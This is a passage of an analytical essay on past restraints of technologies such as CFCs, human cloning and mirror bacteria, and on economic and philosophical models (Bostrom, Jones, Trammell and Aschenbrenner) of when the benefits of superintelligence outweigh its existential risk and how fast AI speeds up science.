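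A loss of two-thirds of the ozone is a good estimate of what unlimited use of CFCs would have done, but it greatly overstates what depended on the 1987 agreement. Governments would surely have acted before losses got that far, and several had already banned most CFC sprays in the 1970s. Without the agreement, a ten-year delay in the cuts is more believable. If annual production had grown 3 percent a year, it would have been a third higher by the time the cuts began. The most common CFC stays in the air for about a century, so the extra gas would have done damage for generations.

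People lost little by giving up CFCs because the replacements were good. Refrigerator makers switched to other gases, sprays used hydrocarbons or pumps, and electronics companies found they could clean many parts with water or stop cleaning them. But some important substitutes were not yet on sale when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had mostly dropped its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. The main new refrigerant reached the market only around 1990. Manufacturers had little reason to develop a more expensive gas while CFCs were cheap and legal, so the treaty helped create the substitutes that made it easy to obey.

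Governments were less strict about CFCs where there was no good substitute. They let manufacturers keep using them in asthma inhalers until other propellants were ready. The replacements also did some harm, because many of the new refrigerants are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those refrigerants too. The benefit of keeping the ozone layer far outweighs these drawbacks.

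### Human cloning and mirror bacteria

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries have since banned *reproductive cloning*, which would produce a baby genetically identical to an existing person, and there is no confirmed case of it.

People seem to have lost little by not cloning humans. Most people who can't conceive naturally can use fertility treatment, use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt. Some scientists had hoped to get cells that matched a patient from cloned embryos, but in 2006 and 2007 researchers found a way to make similar cells from skin. Holding cloning back probably prevented more harm than it caused, because cloning in animals led to many miscarriages and deformities. Human cloning might have become safer with practice, as fertility treatment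 did, but doctors would have had to practice on children.

Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, are a more recent case. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. It couldn't evolve from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one.

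In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of these scientists had hoped to create such cells themselves. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognize many bacteria by the shape of their molecules and could fail to recognize mirror versions. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small wounds or the gut, and the immune system normally kills them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply until they killed the host. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, so mirror bacteria might spread through soil and water like an invasive species and keep infecting people, animals and crops.

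One could design mirror bacteria to need a nutrient that exists only in laboratories. But the bacteria might evolve to live without it, and once a safe version existed, someone else could fairly easily remove the safeguard. The scientists don't think mirror antibiotics or resistant crops would solve the problem, because they couldn't protect whole ecosystems. They acknowledge their analysis is uncertain and say most of them were skeptical at first.

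Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs. Mirror bacteria might manufacture these molecules, but chemists can already make many of them directly. Adamala and colleagues therefore want to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would not add restrictions on other work with mirror molecules. Under this proposal, people would keep most of the known benefits and lose only what living cells could add, perhaps cheaper production.

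This could underestimate the loss, since people often find unforeseen uses for a technology. But some of these scientists had spent years working toward mirror life, so they had good reason to look for benefits and mention any they found.

In an article for Think Global Health written before June 2025, two of the scientists reported that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. The two scientists didn't think voluntary restraint was enough and wanted governments to turn it into lasting policy. They also noted that nobody had yet settled where to draw the line between permitted chemistry and forbidden biology.

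The scientists who warned in 2024 against creating mirror bacteria expected that it could become feasible within 10 to 30 years. That puts the earliest date at about 2034, so in 2026 researchers are still giving up almost nothing by holding back. Restraint will be harder when a laboratory could build mirror bacteria and has a commercial reason to try.

### Whether restraint needs a good substitute

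Barnett and colleagues, who argue in the Mechanize essay that the course of technology is largely fixed, think societies can easily hold a technology back when something else works about as well and costs little more. Countries can give up nuclear power because they have coal, gas and hydroelectric dams, but they have not given up nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than any alternative. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

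The restraints that last may mostly be the ones that cause the smallest losses, in which case they would not be typical. Suppose there are ten technologies, and going without them would mean a yearly loss of 1 unit for the first, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10. If governments maintain a ban only when the loss is 3 units or less, the average loss from the surviving bans will be 2 units, compared with 5.5 for all ten technologies. We would then learn very little from a list of successful bans about how much a society would lose by giving up something irreplaceable.

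CFCs, cloning and mirror bacteria fit this pattern well, but Germany fits it only in part. For the companies that sold electricity and most of their customers, coal was a close substitute. But its pollution killed people whom nobody could identify, because a death from air pollution looks like any other death from heart or lung disease. Golden rice fits even less well, because children in India who lacked vitamin A often had no adequate alternative, and their families had little influence over the decision.

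A restraint can last even when it causes large losses, as long as the people who could end it bear little of the loss or don't notice it. This is a weaker condition than the one in the Mechanize essay. The record therefore includes some large losses, and a ban's survival is poor evidence that its losses are small.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that restraint is more common than people assume. She lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided, including genetic engineering of humans and geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Another example is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators effectively blocked human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s because of safety concerns. Penicillin treats the infection, but it often doesn't reach people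 in poor countries in time to prevent heart damage. The restriction may still have done little harm, because there was no licensed vaccine nearly two decades after it ended.

Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, studied nuclear power, geoengineering and *challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have shown sooner that the COVID-19 vaccines worked. Regulators and companies relied instead on ordinary trials, which also worked but took weeks or months longer because researchers had to wait for people to catch the disease, while thousands were dying every day. Governments and companies had strong reasons to hurry, but medical ethics still kept them from using challenge trials.

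The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that we tend to underestimate restraint because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether people held back or never much wanted the technology. A weapon that generals considered useless, for example, is not a case of restraint. Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning is a genuine counterexample, but argue that it proves little because cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage.

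Nuclear weapons are the most useful test, because their military advantage was obvious. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan all explored building them and stopped, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. Some of these countries were protected by the United States or gave up their programs under American pressure, but Sweden and Switzerland had no formal guarantee of protection. A country can therefore forgo a powerful weapon without a perfect replacement, though other countries have always kept their nuclear weapons. After governments agreed in the 1970s to ban biological weapons, the Soviet Union continued to develop them in secret.

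Barnett and colleagues could explain each of these cases by saying that the substitute was better than it looked, or that the advantage was smaller or slower to arrive. Testing their claim properly would require rating the substitutes for a range of technologies before knowing which restraints had lasted, and none of these catalogues does this. They show that governments sometimes hold back technologies with large benefits, but they contain no clear case in which every major country gave up something that promised a quick and overwhelming advantage. Several of the restraints that failed still delayed the technology for some time. The American restrictions on encryption lasted a few years, which would be too short for anyone who wanted to prevent a technology forever but might be enough for someone trying to make it safer.

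## How the cost of going without enters decisions about existential risk

Economists could estimate what children in India lost while golden rice was delayed, and compare it with the harm that opponents feared. Decisions about advanced AI require the same comparison, but the possible benefits and harms are both far larger. *Superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task, might cure most diseases, and it might kill everyone. The second possibility is an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential.

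Philosophers and economists have built models to work out how large an existential risk from a technology must be before people would be better off without it. Most of the numbers are guesses, but the models are still useful for finding out which assumptions matter, and the assumed baseline matters a great deal.

Another important assumption is whose welfare counts. Someone who takes a *person-affecting view* judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist, while someone who takes an *impersonal view* also counts its effects on everyone who will or could exist. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, which is a loss on either view, but only on the impersonal view is it a further loss that nobody would be born afterward.

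### The case for launching soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view, here judging outcomes by how they affect people now alive. Although he is best known for warning about existential risk, he thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without much better medicine everyone now alive will die within decades.

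In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07 percent a year, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If *x* is the chance that it goes badly, launching raises life expectancy when

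(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. Bostrom also gives a general version of the condition:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterward were twice as good, the threshold would rise only from 97 to 99 percent, because the extra years alone already make it high. If superintelligence extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33 percent at the same quality of life and 67 percent at double the quality.

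The 97 percent figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one now. Bostrom considers people who discount later years by 3 percent a year. For them, his formulas give a threshold of about 44 percent for launching now rather than never, because most of the 1,400 years are worth almost nothing to them.

### Why the best delay is often short

People could also launch later, after more research on safety. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r*. In Bostrom's model, the wait that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is

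wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. The table applies the formula to several cases, assuming no discounting and no change in the quality of life.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
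| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. During that year 1 person in 40 dies, and each of them had a 50 percent chance of a very long life, so waiting loses about 1.25 points. This is much less than the gain, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 19 percent, the gain and loss from waiting another year are both about 2 points, so there is no longer any reason to wait.

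The best delays tend to be short because fast safety research soon lowers the risk and very slow research isn't worth waiting for. Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls at a slow to moderate pace. But delays are also short because, in the model, launching can be the best choice even when the risk is still high. If the risk falls by 5 percent a year, launching at the best moment still carries a 32 percent chance that everybody dies.

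Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after engineers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In a more detailed model, he therefore often finds it best to move quickly until that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing them and wait longer if it keeps failing. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

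### If the medicine would arrive anyway

The 40 years in Bostrom's simplest model is based on the assumption that death rates would never improve without superintelligence. This resembles the mistake of comparing electric light with darkness rather than with other lamps, because scientists using ordinary tools or narrower kinds of AI might eventually develop the same therapies.

Suppose they would do so in 30 years, and 1 person in 40 dies each year until then. The following calculation uses only Bostrom's formulas and mortality figures, though he does not make it himself.

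chance of surviving 30 years = e^(−30/40) ≈ 0.472

life expectancy without superintelligence = 40 × (1 − 0.472) + 1,400 × 0.472 ≈ 682 years

threshold = 1 − 682 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 51%

So the highest risk at which an immediate launch raises life expectancy falls from 97 percent to about 51 percent. If the therapies would arrive in 10 years, it falls to about 21 percent.

| Same therapies arrive without superintelligence in | Life expectancy without it | Threshold for launching now |
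|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 years | 97% |
| 100 years | 152 years | 89% |
| 50 years | 430 years | 69% |
| 30 years | 682 years | 51% |
| 10 years | 1,099 years | 21% |

The threshold in each row is about 97 percent of the chance that an average person dies before the therapies arrive. Someone who is unsure about the date can average the rows. If the therapies are equally likely to take 30 years or never come, the threshold is 74 percent.

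The acceptable risk also varies between people. A young adult with a 5 percent chance of dying in the next 30 years would gain from an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 3 percent. For an old person with a 90 percent chance of dying in that time, the threshold is about 89 percent. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor favors an earlier launch.

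He also accepts that a medical breakthrough could make a much longer delay worthwhile. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than waiting 10 years does at present. He tests an extreme case in which mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as engineers have a system capable of superintelligence and the pause before launch begins. The best pauses become somewhat longer if people discount the future at 3 percent, and can become much longer at 1.5 percent.

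But Bostrom treats this as a variation on his main results, partly because he thinks clinical trials would prevent AI weaker than superintelligence from reducing deaths quickly. Trials would presumably also slow therapies devised by superintelligence, yet in his model mortality falls on the day of the launch. If those therapies took 10 years to reach patients, and the same ones would have arrived in 30 years without superintelligence, the threshold would drop from 51 to 38 percent. How quickly medicine would advance without superintelligence is an empirical question, and the answer changes the threshold more than most of the paper's refinements do.

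### Whether life expectancy is the right measure

The mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future people, whom many existing people care about. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, arguing that old people's concern for their grandchildren favors waiting while young people's concern for their grandparents favors hurrying, so the two roughly cancel. But this argument covers only people who are already alive. Someone who wants humanity to continue after their own death has a reason for caution that nothing in the model offsets.

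Haggstrom also thinks the model ignores what people want for themselves. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. He also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. That argument doesn't depend on his guess about what risk people would accept. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

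Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies, while readers will remember the case for speed. Bostrom tells readers in a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the numbers, and says he left the impersonal analysis for future work that "might never get done". This candid admission supports Häggström's worry that readers will get only half of the argument.

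Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies then has the same value as the certain death of 97 percent of people. So if the first is acceptable in exchange for a chance at 1,400 years of life, it should also be acceptable to kill about 8 billion people so that the other 250 million can live that long. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet the gamble with everyone's life seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because the 250 million survivors in the other case could have descendants.

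A defender of the model could say that the second plan is worse because it sacrifices some people for others. But if a lottery chose the victims, everyone would face the same odds as in the gamble. The defender could also distinguish killing people from letting a technology develop, but that hardly excuses a company that launches a system knowing it will probably kill everyone. The objection does not refute Bostrom's more modest claim that launching below the threshold raises life expectancy, but it does undermine the inference that the risk is therefore acceptable.

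The deaths during a delay still matter despite these objections. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, and if superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, even a short delay would be a terrible loss.

### How quickly extra income loses value

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model is extra years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones starts with extra income instead. In his first model, people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

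They should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. If *v* is this ratio, the best time to stop is when

v = yearly growth ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar does less for them. How fast it rises depends on a number economists call γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth.

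When γ is 1, *v* reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent. When γ is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2 percent. If the AI were twice as dangerous, the target ratio would be 5. Americans are already past that, so in all three cases they should never turn it on.

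The answers differ so much because, if γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make life. With γ at 2, an average American's welfare on the scale Jones uses is 6 a year and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would raise that person's welfare by only a sixth.

In Jones's second model, the risk occurs once, at launch, and consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

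| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lifespans doubled | Infinite consumption and lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% | 27% |

Ordinary growth is a substitute for AI here, as canals were for railroads. With γ at 2, people who get 2 percent growth without AI will eventually come close to the ceiling on utility. If they had no growth without AI, the highest risk they would accept for infinite consumption would be 14 percent instead of 7.

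Longer lives change the answer because their value doesn't level off as the value of extra money does. A person with a hundred times more money can't get a hundred times more enjoyment from it, but a person who lives 200 years gets twice as many years as one who lives 100. As Jones puts it, reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk. This is why the acceptable risk rises from 2 to 27 percent even under the most cautious assumptions in the table.

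That jump again depends on the baseline, because Jones assumes that mortality never falls without AI. With 10 percent growth and γ at 2, his equations give a highest acceptable risk of 29 percent under that assumption, 15 percent if the same halving of mortality would have come 30 years later without AI, and 9 percent if it would have come 10 years later. Jones does not work out the last two cases. He also cautions that his calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10 percent of the population, and many people think extinction is worse.

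Economists mostly use values of γ of 1 or more, and Jones finds it unappealing that a value of 1 would justify almost any risk for infinite consumption. But the ceiling that comes with higher values may be misleading too. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a 2024 extension of the paper, reports the economist Philip Trammell's point that new technologies may raise the ceiling itself. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't have bought antibiotics. If AI led to equally important new goods, a model with a fixed ceiling would undervalue AI.

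Houlden also added ordinary growth to Jones's first model, and in one case the best time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. A further version let people pause first and make the AI safer. The original results suggested that a pause was worthwhile only if it reduced the risk quickly and people either discounted the future little or gained a lot from extra consumption. In August 2025 Houlden announced an error in the code, which had found the best answer near its starting point rather than the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some further cases, but the article still contains the old table, which is therefore not reliable evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

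### If future people count

Bostrom made the best-known impersonal argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Humanity could last for a very long time and spread far beyond Earth, so every year of delay wastes a great deal of potential welfare, but extinction would waste all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of that future on average, which makes a delay of a few decades trivial by comparison. Bostrom still says that, on this view, very long delays could be best if they lower existential risk.

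By contrast, if most of that future is possible only with superintelligence, a permanent ban might lose nearly as much as extinction would. The impersonal argument therefore favors waiting over abandoning the technology.

Waiting can also be dangerous, because people face a *background risk*, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe while the technology is absent. In a 2021 model that Bostrom cites, Damon Binder weighs the background risk of extinction against the risk of launching. In his model, waiting is best as long as each year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the yearly background risk.

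The same rule gives very different answers on the two views because background risk covers different things on each. On the person-affecting view, background risk includes ordinary deaths, which Bostrom's models set at 2.5 percent a year so that people have 40 years left on average. On the impersonal view, it includes only catastrophes that would end humanity's future, since new people replace those who die. Suppose again that the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

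| Background risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (ordinary deaths in Bostrom's models) | 9 years | 19% |
| 0.1% (an assumed risk of extinction) | 38 years | 1% |
| 1 in 870,000 (an upper estimate for natural extinction) | 102 years | 0.001% |

Safety research is unlikely to keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for a century, so the last row is only a limit. The 38-year wait is easier to imagine, and it shows how much people alive today could lose if decisions followed the impersonal view. If 1 in 40 of those still living died each year, as Bostrom assumes, about 60 percent would be dead before the wait ended.

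People who hold a person-affecting view don't accept that demand, because they think nobody is harmed by never being born. Even on the impersonal view, long delays are justified only if humanity can expect a long future. If humanity will always face a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, it can expect to survive only about 100 more years. Reducing today's risk by one percentage point is then worth about one year, not 10 million. The argument therefore works only if the present danger is temporary, and the philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people usually assert this without much defense.

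### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, try to supply that defense, and argue that faster progress could make humanity safer in the long run. They first consider dangers that depend on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage in which it can make terrible weapons but can't yet defend against them. Each year in this stage carries a risk of extinction of about 1 percent. The chance of surviving is

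chance of survival = e^(−yearly risk × number of years)

If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is about 37 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 61 percent. If progress stops partway, the risk continues forever and extinction eventually becomes certain.

This works only if a safer stage comes later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it probably will, because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Much like Jones, they reason that as people get richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more. The risk may therefore rise while a society is getting richer and fall once it is rich enough, and faster growth would bring the safer years sooner. Economists call this rise and fall a *Kuznets curve*, and some find it in pollution.

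Thorstad considers this the best argument that the danger is temporary, according to *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*. He objected that in an early version of the model the danger came from consumption, so a rich society could reduce it by consuming less. In reality the worst dangers probably come from technology, and consuming less would do little to reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model is robust to this criticism. More advanced technology raises the risk in that model, but people can lower it by banning dangerous processes or paying for protection such as pandemic detection.

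The argument is much weaker for risks that come from developing a technology than for risks that come from having it. Suppose scientists will run ten dangerous experiments, each with a 2 percent chance of ending the world. Humanity has about an 82 percent chance of surviving all ten, whether they take ten years or fifty, and would have a better chance if the scientists stopped early. If experiments are more dangerous when several run at once, faster progress could increase the risk.

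In their slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the creation of an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of this kind of risk. In the models of Bostrom and Jones, launching superintelligence is also a risk of this kind. So the finding that faster progress is safer doesn't directly address the danger that worries most people who want to slow AI down.

Faster progress can also get ahead of safeguards that take a fixed amount of time, such as a treaty that needs twenty years of negotiation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct a case in which safety measures improve with the passage of time rather than with technology, and speeding up technology reduces humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero.

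According to the 2025 slides, the argument favors faster AI only if one believes that AI speeds up all areas of technology, that the danger depends mainly on the level of technology or at least doesn't rise much faster than the pace of development, and that governments strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

There is good reason to doubt that last condition. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP every year to reduce the risk from AI is worthwhile even if one gives no weight to future generations. The right amount depends on how well the spending would work, which nobody knows,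 but he thinks society is very likely spending too little.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the safety spending may come too late. If an advanced AI's values become fixed before people understand that growth is raising the risk, people may never take the measures that would have reduced it.

By December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner had framed their conclusion as a growth rate that minimizes existential risk, which they write is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster progress makes people both richer and safer until growth reaches that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between wealth and safety. Nobody knows whether the world is now above or below that rate.

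Their argument also concerns technology as a whole. They say it has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI research. Someone could accept the argument and still oppose making mirror bacteria, since banning them would slow very little else.

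## What progress would look like without more advanced AI

In Bostrom's simplest model, the highest risk worth taking to launch superintelligence falls from 97 to 51 percent if scientists would develop the same medicine within 30 years without it, but nobody knows whether they would. People who argue about this also tend to have different scenarios in mind, and at least three are worth separating.

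| World | What people have | What they go without |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen AI | Today's models, used as much as they are now | All later AI |
| Specialized AI | Today's general models, used more widely, and better systems for particular tasks | More capable general models |
| Delayed superintelligence | AI of every kind, improving slowly | Superintelligence, for some decades |

Hardly anyone proposes freezing AI. Proposals for a pause usually cover only the most capable general models, and would let people keep using smaller ones and find new uses for existing ones. The right baseline for such a pause is specialized AI, followed by delayed superintelligence if the pause ends. Estimates based on frozen AI, or on no new technology at all, will overstate how much progress would be lost.

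### Why progress might falter

Scientists may be running out of easy discoveries. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others on the worry that ideas are getting harder to find. The worry is easiest to see in a simple equation:

growth from new ideas = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity falls by 5 percent a year, the number of researchers has to double about every 14 years to keep growth steady, and no country can do that forever.

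Progress becomes harder still if populations shrink. The economist Charles Jones argued in *The End of Economic Growth?* that a shrinking population would eventually produce too few new ideas to keep raising living standards. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year forever, all future research would add up to only 100 years of work at today's level. But the world's population is still growing, and poorer countries could train many more scientists than they do now. Jones's argument therefore counts heavily against giving up advanced AI forever, but much less against delaying it by 20 years.

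American income per head has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Codreanu and colleagues mention government debt and aging populations as threats to that record. If growth fell to 1 percent, Americans would still be 35 percent richer after 30 years, compared with 81 percent richer at 2 percent growth.

According to *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labor would make economies grow at least ten times faster. AI would then be the source of nearly all growth, so stopping it would be like halting technology itself. The essay compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880.

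The comparison is a good one, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It gives reason to expect large losses from a long pause on AI, provided AI can replace most human labor, including the physical work of running experiments. City dwellers without electricity would have lost little in the 1880s, when they had gas, but far more by 1920. Even a short pause in the spread of electricity would have delayed some of what came later, as a late Green Revolution would have.

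### Why it might continue

Past progress came from many sources, including better seeds and vaccines. Most research that doesn't depend on more capable AI would continue in all three worlds.

Scientists would also keep the AI they already have, which is much better than it was a year ago. By September 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems with a reward of $1 million each. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, Matt von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a physics calculation from his former field that seemed out of reach because it required so much computation. Anthropic's model Claude did it about a month later.

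AI has helped much less with laboratory work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports far less acceleration in drug discovery and experimental biology. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check what it does.

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But 44 percent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Their backlogs of untested hypotheses had grown in 41 percent of cases and shrunk in about a quarter. Of the scientists who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output.

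These are scientists' own estimates, and the respondents came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Other surveys are even weaker evidence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out, the figure came from 250 people answering a hypothetical question, and it doesn't show that discovery has sped up.

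A scientist who works 45 hours a week and saves seven of them with AI can do about 18 percent more research, assuming nothing else holds them back. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) describes scenarios, not forecasts, in which current AI about doubles research output in statistics and computer science. Automating every stage that isn't physical would multiply that output by 15 or 16.

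If research productivity falls 5 percent a year, an 18 percent gain makes up for about three years of decline, a doubling for about 14 years, and a sixteenfold gain for about 54 years. With frozen AI, the gain happens once and the decline gradually cancels it. With specialized AI, the gain might keep growing for some time as more scientists adopt the tools and engineers improve them. That could sustain progress through a delay of a few decades, at least in fields where scientists work mostly on computers.

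### How many people would die in the meantime

About 62 million people die each year, mostly from diseases of old age and other medical problems. Ordinary medicine would probably keep reducing death rates during a delay, and better AI tools might reduce them faster. The table shows how much this matters over 30 years, using illustrative rates of decline and holding the population's size and ages fixed.

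| Yearly fall in death rates | Deaths over 30 years |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 billion |
| 1.5% | 1.5 billion |
| 5% | 1.0 billion |
| 10% | 0.6 billion |

Superintelligence could prevent at most the deaths in the right-hand column, and fewer if its treatments took years to reach patients. Steady medical improvement of 1.5 percent a year would reduce the deaths from a 30-year delay by only a fifth. Medicine would have to improve several times faster to make the delay much less deadly.

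A breakthrough against aging would justify a much longer wait for superintelligence, and Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. Critics of his paper have pointed out that he never estimates how likely it is. For medicine, he shows only what would happen if death rates changed. He treats safety research much more carefully, dividing progress after engineers have a capable system into four stages and comparing eight scenarios.

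This is a fair criticism. Bostrom's point that clinical trials would slow any improvement is strongest for a delay of a few years. In his main results, death rates stay constant for as long as people wait, which is least plausible in the cases where he finds a long wait is best. A better model would assign probabilities to a range of dates for major medical advances.

### Whether medicine lacks ideas or trials

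Those probabilities depend partly on how much of medicine's slowness comes from a shortage of intelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). That would make research about ten times faster. Suppose AI can't shorten a share *s* of the time it takes to develop a treatment, and makes everything else *k* times faster. Then

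overall speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

| Share of the time that AI can't shorten | Everything else 2 times faster | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

A tenfold speedup is possible only if trials, laboratory work and approval make up no more than a tenth of the time, or if AI makes those stages faster too. Researchers spend an estimated 28.6 percent of their time gathering data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), and this work is often physical. If AI could not speed up data gathering at all, research could become at most 3.5 times faster, before counting time spent on trials.

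Robots could take over some of this work, but not soon in every field. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

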